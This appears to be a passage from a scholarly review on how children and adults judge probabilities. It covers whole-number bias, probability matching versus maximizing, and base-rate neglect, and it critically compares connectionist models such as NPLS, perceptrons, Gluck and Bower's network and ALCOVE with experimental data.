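O'Grady and Xu attributed the effect of the ratio to the approximate number system. If a child's estimates of the two proportions are noisy, she will sometimes mistake the worse tray for the better one, and more often when the proportions are close. In this explanation, she always picks the tray that looks better and errs only when she misjudges the proportions, whereas a well-trained NPLS network estimates the proportions correctly but still picks the worse tray some of the time. Under both explanations, accuracy rises gradually with the ratio. However, a longer look at the trays should help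 a child whose estimates are noisy and make little difference to one who chooses as the network does.

O'Grady and colleagues tested the role of number sense in adults by measuring how finely each person could distinguish numbers of dots. The correlation between the imprecision of adults' number sense and their accuracy with the trays was −0.32 in the first experiment (30 adults with a reliable score) and −0.39 in the second (19 adults). Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that people do not use the approximate number system for these judgments.

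That conclusion goes too far. Both correlations are in the direction that the number-sense explanation predicts, and together they give about −0.35, which chance alone would produce only about 2% of the time. Liu and Su also cite research in which people with a sharper number sense did better on probability tasks. A stronger objection comes from a model that O'Grady and colleagues tried. It treats each proportion as a single quantity on a mental number line, with noise that grows with its size:

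P(correct) = Φ((*r* − 1) ÷ (*w*√(*r*² + 1)))

Here *r* is the ratio of ratios, *w* is the imprecision of the person's number sense, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the average measured *w* of about 0.16, accuracy should be 66% when *r* is 1.1 and over 99% when *r* is 2. The adults' choices did not fit these predictions well. People may still use number sense to estimate the number of marbles of each colour and then combine the estimates in some rougher way.

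But noise in the estimates cannot explain choices below chance. Wang and colleagues attribute these to whole-number bias, the tendency to consider only the whole numbers in a fraction or proportion. They suggest that school lessons on counting and whole numbers temporarily interfere with an earlier ability to use proportions.

*Whole number bias in children's probability judgments* (O'Grady and Xu, 2018) gives the best evidence about this error. O'Grady and Xu asked children aged 7 to 10 to count the marbles in 24 pairs of small groups, with no time limit, and worked out which of four rules each child followed. The rules were to pick the group with more winning marbles, fewer losing marbles, a larger difference between winners and losers, or a higher proportion of winners. Forty of the children also did a task with larger groups that appeared for only 1.5 seconds.

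Of these 40 children, 24 picked the group with more winners, six used the difference and ten used the proportion. None chose by avoiding losing marbles, which matters because that rule would have given the right answer in all of the 2020 study's conditions. The children's rules also predicted their performance in the timed task. The correlation was 0.66 on trials where number and proportion conflicted and almost zero on trials where the totals were equal, so haste alone does not explain the error.

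These results point to differences between children that the simulation leaves out, because its line gives every child of a given age the same chance of using frequency at a given ratio. If 60% of children instead always chose the tray with more winners and the rest compared proportions, then on a very hard problem the first group would always be wrong and the second would be right about half the time, for an overall accuracy of 20%. This matches the simulated eight-year-olds at a ratio of 1.1, without any child changing strategy. On easy problems, though, the same mixture gives at most 40%, less than the 60% in the simulation, so some children probably do change strategy or misjudge which tray has more winners.

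In their second experiment, O'Grady and Xu showed that feedback could change the rule a child used. Children aged 6 to 11 who used a wrong rule played 12 rounds with a picture of a gumball machine, which gave a winning marble for each correct choice and a losing one for each mistake. Half of the children saw only rounds on which their own rule gave the wrong answer. On four later test rounds, these children were right 74% of the time, compared with 32% for children who had seen a random mix of rounds. O'Grady and Xu conclude that the children fell back on an intuitive grasp of proportions. But some may only have learned to reverse their old rule. That would also have worked if the old rule gave the wrong answer on most of the test rounds, as the score of 32% suggests.

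Counting seems to be part of the problem. In *Attending to Relations* (Hurst and Cordes, 2018), children aged 6 to 10 chose between spinners with red and blue sections. They did better than chance when each colour formed one unbroken area. When lines divided the colours into pieces, they often picked the spinner with more red pieces, even if less of it was red. *Development of Proportional Reasoning* (2008) reports a similar pattern in a matching task, where children made errors with countable units only when they could match the numbers directly. In *When Simple Counting Fails*, children aged 5 to 7 successfully used proportions to compare how common an event was in two groups of people, in stories where counting did not help.

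It is less clear whether schooling causes the bias. Two findings support the idea. Hurst and Cordes did not find the bias in four- and five-year-olds, and *How many apples make a quarter* (2020), a study of 565 children aged 7 to 12, found that trouble with separate objects depended on what children knew about fractions. But *Non-symbolic Ratio Reasoning in Kindergarteners* traces the choices of children just starting school to rules that use only one of the two quantities. Age and schooling also increase together, so a difference between younger and older children is not enough to show that lessons caused it.

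If the interference is temporary, it lasts into adulthood. In the second experiment by O'Grady and colleagues, 19 university students saw each pair of trays for half a second. When the worse tray held more target marbles, their odds of choosing correctly were about 93% lower than with trays of equal totals. The drop in accuracy was smaller when the target marbles in the worse tray were larger. NPLS cannot reproduce this effect because it has no input for size.

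The schooling explanation also assumes that infants use proportions and that children later lose some of that skill for a while. The failed replication by Placì and colleagues, in which preschoolers did no better than infants, makes the first assumption uncertain. Children may never have had a reliable sense of proportion that lessons could disturb. Szkudlarek and Brannon's *First and Second Graders Successfully Reason About Ratios* provides better evidence of the skill at school age. It found that 85 children aged 6 to 8 judged approximate ratios well, with both dots and numerals, and improved with age.

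### Matching and maximizing

Wang and colleagues conclude from their values of β that children shift from matching towards maximizing with age. On the easiest total-equal problems, the simulated six-year-olds chose correctly about 80% of the time, and the simulated seven-year-olds almost always did. If those problems used the same proportions as the adult experiment, 0.70 and 0.05, and the networks had learned them perfectly, a β of about 1.7 would produce 80% correct choices and a β of about 5.7 would produce 99%.

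But β would then have to more than triple between the ages of six and seven. As with the chimpanzees and human adults, less complete learning could produce the same gap. If 40% of the six-year-olds' networks had stopped near 0.5 and chosen at random, while the other 60% always chose the better tray, the group would also score 80%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that children facing a hard choice may explore before they exploit what they know. This explanation suits a game in which players must try each option to learn its reward. But a picture of two trays shows all the marbles, so choosing the worse tray reveals nothing new about its contents.

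Studies of repeated choice are also evidence against a steady move towards maximizing with age. In a game Morton Weir reported in 1964, only one of three knobs ever paid out, and only some of the time. Children of about three to five settled on that knob more consistently than children of seven to ten, who often tried patterns of responses. Young adults did better again. In 1967 Peter Derks and Marianne Paclisanu found that young children also came closer to maximizing than older ones when predicting which of two outcomes would come next. To fit such results, β in NPLS would have to be high in early childhood and lower in the middle years of school.

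A young child who keeps pressing the same knob may not be deliberately maximizing, because she may only be repeating a response that was recently rewarded. Weir's game is also a poor test of matching as the modellers define it. If one knob gives a reward 66% of the time and the others never do, then *p*₁ ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃) is 1, so a perfect matcher would press the rewarded knob every time, just like a maximizer. With β = 2, NPLS would press it only 75% of the time, even after learning the reward probabilities exactly.

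More recent work suggests that experience within a single session matters as well as age. Plate and colleagues (2018) had children aged 4 to 11 and adults search for rewards in places that each had a fixed probability of giving one. Both groups shifted towards the places most likely to give a reward as the session went on, and the adults did so more efficiently. A fixed β for each age cannot represent this shift. NPLS would need a rule by which β grows with practice, and that rule would have to explain why the youngest children in Weir's game needed so little practice.

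## Experiments on repeated choice: where probability matching comes from

The game with the lights is the standard way to study probability matching. Some versions use positions on a screen or colours of marbles instead. Most run for hundreds of trials so that players can learn from experience which outcome is more common.

Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, ran a typical version of the experiment with 84 young adults. On each of 300 trials, a black ball appeared in one of two squares, and a correct prediction earned a point or a few cents. Participants knew nothing in advance about how the computer chose the square. At first they chose the two squares about equally often, but they soon favoured the more common one. They predicted it on 77% of the last 100 trials, which is more often than exact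 matching would produce but far less often than maximizing would.

### Estes's rule

Theorists in the 1950s could explain a curve of this shape without supposing that people estimate probabilities at all. In 1954 the psychologists William Estes and J. H. Straughan analysed a guessing task with a linear learning rule. Let *p* be the probability that a person predicts green. After each trial, *p* moves a fixed fraction θ of the way towards whatever happened:

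after green: *p* becomes *p* + θ(1 − *p*)

after red: *p* becomes *p* − θ*p*

This is the delta rule for a single input that is always on, with θ as the learning rate. If green comes on with probability π, the average change is πθ(1 − *p*) − (1 − π)θ*p* = θ(π − *p*), so the person ends up matching. The average value of *p* after *n* trials is

π − (π − *p*₀)(1 − θ)ⁿ

where *p*₀ is the starting value. With θ = 0.05, π = 0.7 and a start at 0.5, the average reaches 0.63 after 20 trials and is almost exactly 0.7 after 100.

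A delta-rule network trained on the lights learns an estimate of how often each one comes on, and it needs a separate rule to turn that estimate into a choice. In Estes's theory, people directly learn a tendency to predict each light, so matching follows from learning alone, without a parameter like the damping factor (β) to set. But the theory can't describe someone who knows that green comes on 70% of the time and therefore always predicts it.

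Setting θ to 1 gives the strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift". The person repeats a guess that was right and switches after one that was wrong, which in this task means always predicting the last outcome. Since the last outcome was green 70% of the time, the person predicts green 70% of the time, and so can match perfectly while remembering only one event.

Estes's rule also predicts a recency effect, in which the chance of predicting green is exactly θ higher after a green light than after a red one. Feher da Silva and colleagues report that 65% of the predictions in the last 100 trials repeated the previous outcome. Given the overall rate of 77%, this implies that participants predicted the common side about 80% of the time when it had just come up and about 70% when it had not. A θ of about 0.1 would produce that difference, but the rule would still give an average of 70%, and the observed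 77% is too far above that to be due to chance.

### Perceptrons that match

Michael Dawson and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks in 2009. They used perceptrons, networks whose input units connect directly to an output unit. Each of four inputs stood for a cue, and the cues signalled a reward with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The network received one cue at a time, with a target output of 1 for a reward and 0 for none. Its output came to equal each cue's reward probability, and adjusted quickly when the probabilities changed. The researchers also applied perceptrons to a multi-armed bandit, a choice among several options with unknown rates of reward.

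Dawson and Gupta (2017), in *Probability matching in perceptrons*, trained perceptrons on every combination of the cues. Each training set held 1,600 examples, 100 for each of the 16 combinations, and each cue present had its own independent chance of producing the reward. When cues with chances of 0.2 and 0.4 appeared together, the probability of reward should therefore be 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.52. After training, the outputs of 100 perceptrons accounted for an average of 95% of the variation in the actual probabilities.

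In this study, "matching" means that a perceptron's output equals a probability. The perceptrons made no choices, so the result is about estimation. Dawson and Gupta describe the learning as very quick because the outputs were accurate after 25 to 50 passes through the data, but those passes amount to 40,000 to 80,000 examples.

They also found that the trained weights were nearly identical to the coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each weight can be read as how much a cue changes the logarithm of the odds of reward. Because learning in perceptrons is formally equivalent to some mathematical accounts of classical conditioning, they suggest that researchers studying how animals and people judge the link between a cue and an outcome should try measuring that link by odds ratios.

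Dawson and Gupta's explanation that perceptrons succeed by treating the cues as independent is only approximately right, because independent chances of reward do not simply add up on the scale of log odds. To match the cues of 0.2 and 0.4 exactly, alone and together, a perceptron would have to output 0.13 when no cue is present. For the cues of 0.6 and 0.8, it would have to output 0.34. The true value is 0, and the networks' actual output of about 0.15 was a compromise.

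In a second simulation, two of the four cues, X and Y, affected the reward only through their combination. Under the AND rule, they signalled a reward only when both were present, and under the XOR rule, they signalled one only when exactly one cue was present. The table shows how much of the variation in the actual probabilities the perceptrons' outputs explained.

| Rule for X and Y | Signalled reward probability 0.6 | Signalled reward probability 0.1 |
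|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| XOR | 0.28 | 0.87 |

XOR with a probability of 0.6 is the hardest case because each cue predicts the outcome when it appears alone but rules it out when both appear. If we leave aside the other two cues, a perceptron can do no better than output 0.3 for all four combinations of X and Y, when the correct outputs are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. With a probability of 0.1, it makes the same mistake, but no output is wrong by more than 0.05. The strength of the dependence between cues explained 98% of the differences in performance, whereas the choice between AND and XOR explained only 25%. A network that can add hidden units, such as SDCC, can represent such combinations.

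### Payment, feedback and practice

Estes's rule and the perceptrons both settle at the true probability, however long training lasts and however much a correct answer is worth, but people do not always settle there. *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, 2002) reports three experiments in which payment, feedback and long training each helped to move people towards maximizing. Part of the feedback compared participants' results with what the best strategy would have earned. Even so, most participants maximized only after many hundreds of trials.

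Incentives in other studies have often been small. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, paid two cents for each correct answer over 240 trials. Someone who matched instead of maximizing could expect to lose 0.12 × 240 × 2 cents, or about 58 cents. In another of their experiments, matching cost participants no money, because those who guessed wrong only had to click on the right answer to receive the same payment. Participants in the two experiments chose in much the same way. This suggests that a few cents hardly matter, but leaves open whether larger sums would.

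### Looking for patterns

People may match because they don't believe the sequence is random. A player who thinks the lights follow a hidden rule will try out possible rules, and any plausible rule has green coming on about 70% of the time, so the player guesses green about that often. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, gave people a random sequence and also one with a repeating pattern of 12 outcomes. Those who had matched in the random sequence were more likely to find and exploit the pattern.

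Other results fit this account. People maximize more when they know the order is random. They also maximize more when experimenters alter a sequence to make it look more random, although in practice this makes it less random. Some studies found more maximizing when a second task occupied participants' memory, presumably because they could no longer search. But Schulze, James and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not replicate an effect of this kind in a preregistered study, whose plan they had fixed in advance.

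The account also has a gap, which Koehler and James have pointed out. Someone looking for a pattern could predict green every time until they found one. That would earn more than matching and leave more attention free for the search.

Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested whether matching disappears when patterns cannot help. They told 120 students about a bag of red and green marbles. Half the students watched 40 draws, 30 of them green, and the other half only read the totals. All then bet on 20 more draws at 50 cents each. Some guessed one marble at a time, while others stated how many times they would guess each colour. Students who read the totals and stated two numbers had no sequence to search for patterns and no way to use one.

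Neither change made a detectable difference. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 matched exactly, meaning that their share of green guesses equalled their own estimate of the share of green marbles, and 14 maximized. In a second study, with 123 students and imaginary payments, 46 matched and 11 maximized. Matching in that study was most common among students who had neither seen nor produced a sequence. A search for patterns therefore cannot be the only cause of matching, though it may be one cause when people watch a long sequence.

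### A quick intuition

Koehler and James think matching is usually a mistake that comes from a useful habit. On hearing that 75% of the marbles are green, people effortlessly expect 15 greens in 20 draws. They then use this expectation to decide how many times to guess green, which is a different question. Koehler and James call this "expectation matching".

The students' later judgments support this view. When Koehler and James described both strategies and asked which would earn more, 18 of the 46 exact matchers ranked maximizing higher, while only one of the 14 maximizers preferred matching. In a later experiment by Koehler and James with coins under cups, people who compared the two strategies before playing were more likely to maximize. For many players, then, maximizing had not come to mind. But 28 of the 46 matchers still ranked matching at least as high after seeing both strategies,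 so failing to think of maximizing cannot fully explain matching.

James and Koehler (2011), in *Banking on a Bad Bet*, tried to prevent participants from forming the expectation of "seven out of ten". In one experiment, some participants bet on ten different games, such as drawing a ball from a bingo cage or spinning a wheel, instead of playing one game ten times. The odds were 70% to 30% in every game. Matching was less common among participants who played different games, which don't readily suggest a combined total.

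It is less clear how far this explains the long learning experiments, because most of the evidence comes from tasks in which people know the odds and get no feedback between guesses. After 200 trials with feedback, choices may depend more on habit than on an expected total.

### Recency and exploration

Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to measure how much several causes contribute to probability matching when people do get feedback. Their model keeps a score for each prediction. If the person is searching for patterns, it keeps separate scores for each recent history of outcomes. For someone who thinks each outcome depends on the last one, for example, the model keeps one pair of scores for trials that follow "left" and another for trials that follow "right".

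After each trial, the outcome that occurred gains one point. The old scores for the history in question shrink, which represents recency, and all scores shrink a little further through forgetting. If *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the scores for the common and the rare outcome, then

P(predict the common outcome) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s*(*E*₁ − *E*₀)))

A low value of *s* makes choices more random, which the researchers call exploration. This exploration doesn't help players here, because they learn what both choices would have earned, whichever one they make.

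The typical participant had an *s* of 0.23 and lost about 5% of the old score at each update. Without pattern search, the difference between the scores would stay around 8, for which the formula gives 86%. If the scores never shrank, the difference would keep growing, and even this low *s* would eventually lead to maximizing. The output of a delta-rule network, by contrast, is an average and cannot exceed 1, so with a fixed choice rule, even long practice never leads to maximizing.

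The researchers estimated that 85% of participants searched for patterns, nearly all of them by looking back just one or two outcomes. They simulated the last 100 trials with one cause removed at a time. The rate of choosing the common side rose from 76% to 82% without pattern search, to 89% without recency and to 94% without exploration.

The gains add up to more than the 24 points that separate 76% from perfect maximizing, so the causes overlap and cannot be treated as shares of a total. The experiment did not manipulate any of these causes. The large effect of "exploration" is partly a measure of what the researchers don't know, because the term covers every choice that the rest of the model leaves unexplained, including a player's hunch about a new pattern. The model predicted the choices of participants left out of the fitting slightly better than two rivals did. It gave each actual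 choice a probability of about 59% on average, compared with 58% for a version without pattern search or a separate recency setting, and 55% for a model based on win-stay, lose-shift.

In the first 100 trials, participants' confidence changed in a way that contradicts both this model and Estes's rule. After the rare outcome, they grew more confident in the common side for three trials, less confident on the fourth, and then more confident again. Under Estes's rule, confidence should rise on every trial of an unbroken run of the common outcome. The dip makes sense if people felt that a rare outcome was due, since one that occurs 30% of the time comes up every three or four trials on average. The dip was gone by the last 100 trials, which suggests that expectations about the sequence matter early and give way to learning from feedback.

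Basing choices on a small sample of past events could also explain the overall rate. If one of two outcomes occurs 70% of the time, someone who always predicts the more frequent outcome from the last three trials will choose it 78% of the time, close to the participants' 77%.

### People and baboons

If matching were a basic feature of how animals learn, other primates should match too. Saldana and colleagues gave nearly the same task to adults recruited online and to Guinea baboons, which used touchscreens in their enclosure whenever they liked and earned wheat pellets. The best shape earned a reward 70% of the time, and the alternatives were either one shape with a 30% chance of reward or two with a 15% chance each.

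All 20 baboons were maximizing by the end of 2,400 trials, and most of the change came by the second block of 240. Only a minority of people maximized with two options, but most did with three. The table shows how the researchers classified people's last 60 choices in a 480-trial experiment.

| Pattern of choices | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 13 | 26 |
| Between matching and maximizing | 8 | 6 |
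| Matching | 11 | 2 |
| Random | 6 | 5 |
| Matching or random | 1 | 0 |

Saldana and colleagues conclude that people match when it is easy to look for a pattern and give up when a third option makes it harder. This is plausible, but they did not measure pattern search. The categories are also wide. With only 60 choices, anyone who picked the best option between 57% and 81% of the time could count as a matcher. Comparisons between the species also need some care, because the baboons worked for food and the people for cents.

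When a wrong choice led to a second try that was always rewarded, most baboons stopped maximizing but did not start matching. They mostly touched the same place on the screen whatever shape was there, which saved them the effort of looking. People kept choosing as they had before.

An evolutionary explanation of matching does not fit these results well. Suppose one way of life succeeds in 70% of years and another in the remaining 30%. If everyone chose the first, the population would die out the first year it failed. If a share *q* chooses it, long-run growth depends on 0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0.7. So a population that matches can outgrow one that maximizes. But this applies only when making the same choice puts everyone at risk together, which is not the case in a guessing game. It also does not explain why baboons maximize or why people maximize more often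 with three options.

### Averages that hide individuals

As with the infants who chose between cups, a group can match when none of its members does. Suppose that four out of ten players always predict green and the other six toss a coin. The group predicts green on

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%

of trials. The earnings don't give the mixture away either. The first four players are right 70% of the time and the others 50%, for an average of 58%, exactly what ten true matchers would score.

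The same thing can happen within one person's record. Someone who guesses at random for 150 trials and then predicts green for the next 100 has chosen green 70% of the time overall. A group's learning curve can also look smooth even if each player switches suddenly from guessing to maximizing, because the players switch at different times.

A person who matches steadily may be using one of several strategies. Otto, Markman and Taylor (2010), in *More than One Kind of Probability Matching*, identified two trial-by-trial strategies that both produce matching overall. For example, win-stay, lose-shift and a random choice with 70% odds have the same average but different sequences, because only win-stay, lose-shift depends on the previous outcome. Gaissmaier and Schooler classified more than 30% of participants in one experiment and more than 50% in another as users of win-stay, lose-shift, while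 Feher da Silva and colleagues put the share in their sample at no more than about 15%. The latter point out that people who search for simple patterns also repeat the last outcome quite often.

In each of Koehler and James's studies, 46 individual students matched exactly, so matching is not just a result of averaging across participants. But those students placed only 20 bets, without feedback. In Saldana and colleagues' long experiment with two options, only 11 or 12 of the 39 participants fell in the matching range.

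### What a network of frequencies can explain

A network that learns how often each light comes on can explain why choices start near 50% and drift towards the more common outcome. It can also explain recency, but only if it learns after each event, as with the delta rule. NPLS is trained in batches, so it cannot show recency.

The effect of a third option is harder for NPLS to explain. With β = 2 and perfect learning, its formula exp(−β(1 − *p*)²) gives weights of 0.84, 0.38 and 0.24 to options that pay off 70%, 30% and 15% of the time. The model therefore chooses the best option 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.38) = 69% of the time when there are two options and 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.24 + 0.24) = 64% when there are three, whereas people chose it more often when there were three. The model's two rates are equal, at 77%, when β is about 3. A third option raises the rate only when β is higher than that, and the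 model then chooses the best option too often for probability matching.

The lights come on just as often whether a correct guess earns a dollar or a cent, so payment doesn't change the network's training data and could affect its guesses only through a change in the choice rule. To search for patterns, the network would need a memory of recent outcomes as extra inputs, and some reason to keep searching when they don't help. The students who only read the totals had no sequence of events to learn from, yet they matched about as often as those who watched the draws, so their matching must arise after the probability is known.

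Kharratzadeh and Shultz discuss most of these explanations, including cognitive shortcuts, pattern search and mistaken intuition, and say that their network is "compatible with all these accounts". They argue that matchers must have an internal representation of the probabilities, and that maximizers also need some knowledge of them. The first claim is wrong, because win-stay, lose-shift produces matching without such a representation. The second is true only in a weak sense, because a maximizer needs to know which outcome is more common but not how common it is. They also call matching the norm in humans and animals. Saldana and colleagues cite studies in which pigeons, fish and cockroaches matched, but others in which monkeys and rats tended to maximize.

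This kind of compatibility is weak evidence for the network. The rival accounts make different predictions about whether matching should fall when patterns are useless, when people compare strategies or when the stakes rise. The network makes no prediction about any of these effects, so it fits any outcome. Researchers can reasonably offer it as one component that supplies estimates for another process to use, but they should then test those estimates. Koehler and James's students estimated the share of green marbles at 70% on average, when 75% of the draws had been green. A model of learning from events should predict the size of such errors, and whether they are larger among people who watched the draws than among people who read the totals.

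## Experiments on categories and base rates: three network accounts of neglect

Participants in the engineer–lawyer problem read the base rate as a number, while those in category-learning experiments must learn it case by case, as a network trained on frequency data does. These learners still underuse the base rate on some questions. In one network account, this neglect comes from competition between cues during learning; in another, from a weakening of what the network has already learned; and in a third, from the kinds of problem a person has practised on.

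### A rare and a common disease

In *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, Gluck and Bower (1988) asked 19 students to act as doctors. The students read charts for 250 invented patients, each with at least one of four symptoms, such as stomach cramps or puffy eyes. For each patient, they chose one of two fictitious diseases and then learned the correct answer. One disease was three times as common as the other.

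Symptom 1 occurred in 60% of patients with the rare disease and 20% of those with the common one. Of every 100 patients, 25 had the rare disease, and 15 of these had symptom 1. The other 75 had the common disease, and 15 of these also had symptom 1. A patient with symptom 1 was therefore equally likely to have either disease.

After training, the students estimated what percentage of patients with each symptom had each disease. The table gives their average estimates for the rare disease. The last column shows the weights of Gluck and Bower's network, converted into probabilities.

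| Symptom | Rate in rare and common disease | Correct answer | Base rate ignored | Students | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% and 20% | 50% | 75% | 67% | 72% |
| 2 | 40% and 30% | 31% | 57% | 46% | 48% |
| 3 | 30% and 40% | 20% | 43% | 34% | 35% |
| 4 | 20% and 60% | 10% | 25% | 22% | 11% |

All four estimates lie between the correct answer and total neglect. For symptoms 2 to 4, students could have produced this pattern by leaning towards 50% because they were unsure. That can't be the full explanation, because the correct answer for symptom 1 is already 50%.

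The students did much better when they diagnosed patients from complete charts. Over the last 50 patients, their rate of choosing the rare disease for each combination of symptoms differed from the true probability by only 3 percentage points on average. They neglected the base rate when a question mentioned one symptom and left the other three unspecified.

### Competition between symptoms

Gluck and Bower took their explanation from research on animals. In 1969 Leon Kamin reported that animals which had learned that a light predicts a shock learned almost nothing about a tone that he later added to the light. The light already predicted the shock, so there was no prediction error left to produce learning about the tone. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea in 1972 as an equation that is essentially the delta rule.

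Gluck and Bower's network has one input for each symptom, one output and no hidden units. An input is 1 if the patient has the symptom and 0 otherwise. The target is +1 for the rare disease and −1 for the common one, so an output of *x* corresponds to a probability of (1 + *x*) ÷ 2 for the rare disease.

A version with only symptoms 1 and 4 shows how the competition works. If the two symptoms occur independently within each disease, 100 patients divide up as follows, leaving out those with neither symptom:

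| Symptoms | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 12 | 6 |
| 4 only | 2 | 36 |
| Both | 3 | 9 |

Symptom 4 occurs mostly in the common disease, so its weight becomes strongly negative. When a patient has symptoms 1 and 4, symptom 4 already pushes the output towards the common disease. The error is therefore small for the nine common-disease patients in the last row, so they do little to lower the weight of symptom 1. The 12 rare-disease patients with symptom 1 alone raise that weight, with no other symptom to reduce the error.

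Learning settles when the corrections to each weight cancel out:

30*w*₁ + 12*w*₄ = 15 − 15 = 0

12*w*₁ + 50*w*₄ = 5 − 45 = −40

The left side contains the numbers of patients with symptom 1 (30), symptom 4 (50) and both (12). The right side contains, for each symptom, the number of patients with the rare disease minus the number with the common disease. The solution is *w*₁ = 0.35 and *w*₄ = −0.88. Symptom 1 therefore implies a 68% probability of the rare disease, although it occurs equally often with both diseases.

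With all four symptoms, the weights are 0.430, −0.043, −0.306 and −0.771. They follow from the training data and do not depend on the learning rate. Gluck and Bower used them only to predict the order of the students' four estimates, but the converted values also come close to three of those estimates.

If symptoms compete, symptom 1 should lose some of its apparent value when another symptom becomes a better sign of the rare disease, even if symptom 1 still occurs equally often with both diseases. Simple counting does not predict this loss. In a second experiment, with 34 students, Gluck and Bower made symptom 2 a strong sign of the rare disease and symptom 3 a strong sign of the common one. The average estimate for symptom 1 fell from 67% to 54%, while the estimate for symptom 4, which was also unchanged, rose from 24% to 34%. The network's weights predict 59% for symptom 1 and 40% for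 symptom 4.

Gluck and Bower describe a related effect found in Jean MacMillan's doctoral study. When a symptom was equally common in people with and without a disease, learners came to ignore it and later greatly underestimated how many of the patients had it.

### Absent or unknown

The network codes a symptom as 0 both when the patient does not have it and when nobody has mentioned it. It therefore treats "symptom 1, with nothing else known" as "symptom 1 and no others". In the two-symptom example, 12 of the 18 patients with symptom 1 alone have the rare disease, or 67%. The network's estimate of 68% is nearly right for those patients but wrong for the question the students answered. David Shanks pointed out in 1990 that participants could also confuse the two questions.

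Gluck and Bower's students mostly seem to have distinguished between having only symptom 2 and having symptom 2 in general. When a chart showed symptom 2 and no others, they chose the rare disease 25% of the time, but when asked about symptom 2 in general, they estimated the disease's probability at 46%. The network cannot make this distinction, so its success with the estimates depends partly on how the modellers coded missing information.

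A third experiment removed the ambiguity by replacing each absent symptom with an opposite one, such as constipation in place of diarrhoea. Every patient now had four symptoms from a list of eight, and a symptom not mentioned in the question was clearly unknown. The 36 students still rated symptom 1 as a sign of the rare disease. A network with eight inputs gave the same result, with a weight of 0.224 for symptom 1 and −0.408 for its opposite.

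The published weights show why. The two weights in each pair average about −0.09, a constant pull towards the common disease. A complete chart includes one symptom from each of the four pairs, so the pull totals −0.37, but a question about a single symptom receives only a quarter of that. With the full pull, the network would answer 47% for symptom 1, close to the correct 50%, instead of 61%. The network has learned the base rate but has spread it across all four pairs of inputs, three of which are off when the question is about one symptom.

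### Rivals that store individual cases

Many psychologists explain category learning by memory for individual cases. In the context model, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, a person stores each case with its category and classifies a new case by its similarity to the stored ones. The common disease has more stored cases, so its base rate automatically affects the classification.

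This model cannot produce the students' error. If only stored patients with symptom 1 count, the two diseases tie at 50%. If patients without the symptom also count a little, the estimate for the rare disease falls, because most of those patients have the common one. If every stored patient counts equally, the estimate falls to the rare disease's base rate of 25%.

In *Base-Rate Effects in Category Learning* (1989), William Estes and colleagues compared this kind of model with Gluck and Bower's network on a fixed series of 240 patients. The network predicted the course of learning better. Participants' choices during learning reflected both the base rates and the symptoms almost optimally, but their answers to some test questions again showed substantial neglect of the base rates.

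In *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992) reused that series with 144 students and pairs of opposite symptoms. Once they added forgetting and some background noise to the case-storing model, it fitted the course of learning as well as the network did, and most of the improvement came from the noise. The network could therefore have an advantage only on the test questions after training, which covered all 81 combinations of known and unknown symptoms.

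Students who had to choose a disease given symptom 1 alone chose the rare one 75% of the time. Those who gave a probability put the rare disease at only 56%, which was not clearly above 50%, so the effect on stated probabilities is less certain than the first experiment suggested.

A general bias towards the rare disease would not explain the choices. Students chose the rare disease for 4% of the questions about the opposite of symptom 1, which indicates that disease 14% of the time, but for 22% of the questions about symptom 4, which indicates it 10% of the time. When the chart listed no symptoms, they chose it only 12% of the time, so they knew which disease was more common.

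That last result is a problem for Gluck and Bower's original network, because when every input is 0 its output is also 0, which corresponds to an estimate of 50%. Nosofsky and colleagues fixed this by adding an input that is always on. When Gluck and Bower had tried the same addition on their first experiment, the predicted estimates were about twice as far from the data, and symptom 2 became a sign of the rare disease, contrary to what the students thought.

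Nosofsky and colleagues also tested ALCOVE, a network by John Kruschke that combines the two approaches. Each stored case has a hidden unit that becomes active when the current chart is similar to that case, and the network learns the connections from cases to diseases by correcting errors. Over the 81 combinations, the squared error was 0.67 for the case-storing model, 0.53 for ALCOVE and 0.49 for Gluck and Bower's network with the added input. ALCOVE predicted a rate of 59% for symptom 1, which was correctly above 50% but well below the students' 75%.

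A second experiment used categories for which models that store cases and models that weight each symptom separately make different predictions. Gluck and Bower's network implies that people will classify a typical but unseen example of a category at least as confidently as any example they studied. Of the models tested, only ALCOVE reproduced all the main results. Together, the two experiments give stronger support to learning from errors than to a separate weight for each symptom.

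### The inverse base-rate effect

In 1988 Medin and Stephen Edelson reported a stronger failure to follow base rates. Participants learned that patients with symptoms A and B had one disease and that patients with A and C had another, with the first disease appearing three times as often. They then saw a patient with B and C, a new combination. B and C had each been a perfect sign of their disease, so the base rate favoured the common disease, but most participants chose the rare one. When shown A alone, they chose the common disease.

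Gluck and Bower thought that the delta rule explained this. They argued that A becomes linked to the common disease, so there is less error left for B to correct than for C. But a short calculation shows that a plain delta-rule network cannot produce both results. Each AB patient changes the weights of A and B by equal amounts, and each AC patient changes those of A and C by equal amounts. If all the weights start at zero, then at every moment

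weight of A = weight of B + weight of C

The right-hand side is also the network's output for a patient with B and C, so the network must favour the same disease for BC as for A alone, whereas people favour different diseases in the two cases. Adding an always-on input does not change this, because its weight would always equal that of A. With three AB patients for every AC patient, the network on average favours the common disease for BC early in training and ends with no preference.

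Kruschke's 1996 explanation adds a shift of attention. People learn about AB first because it appears more often. When an AC patient arrives, A leads them to expect the wrong disease, and they reduce the error by moving their attention from A to C. C then becomes a stronger sign of its disease than B is of the other disease, and also attracts more attention when B and C appear together.

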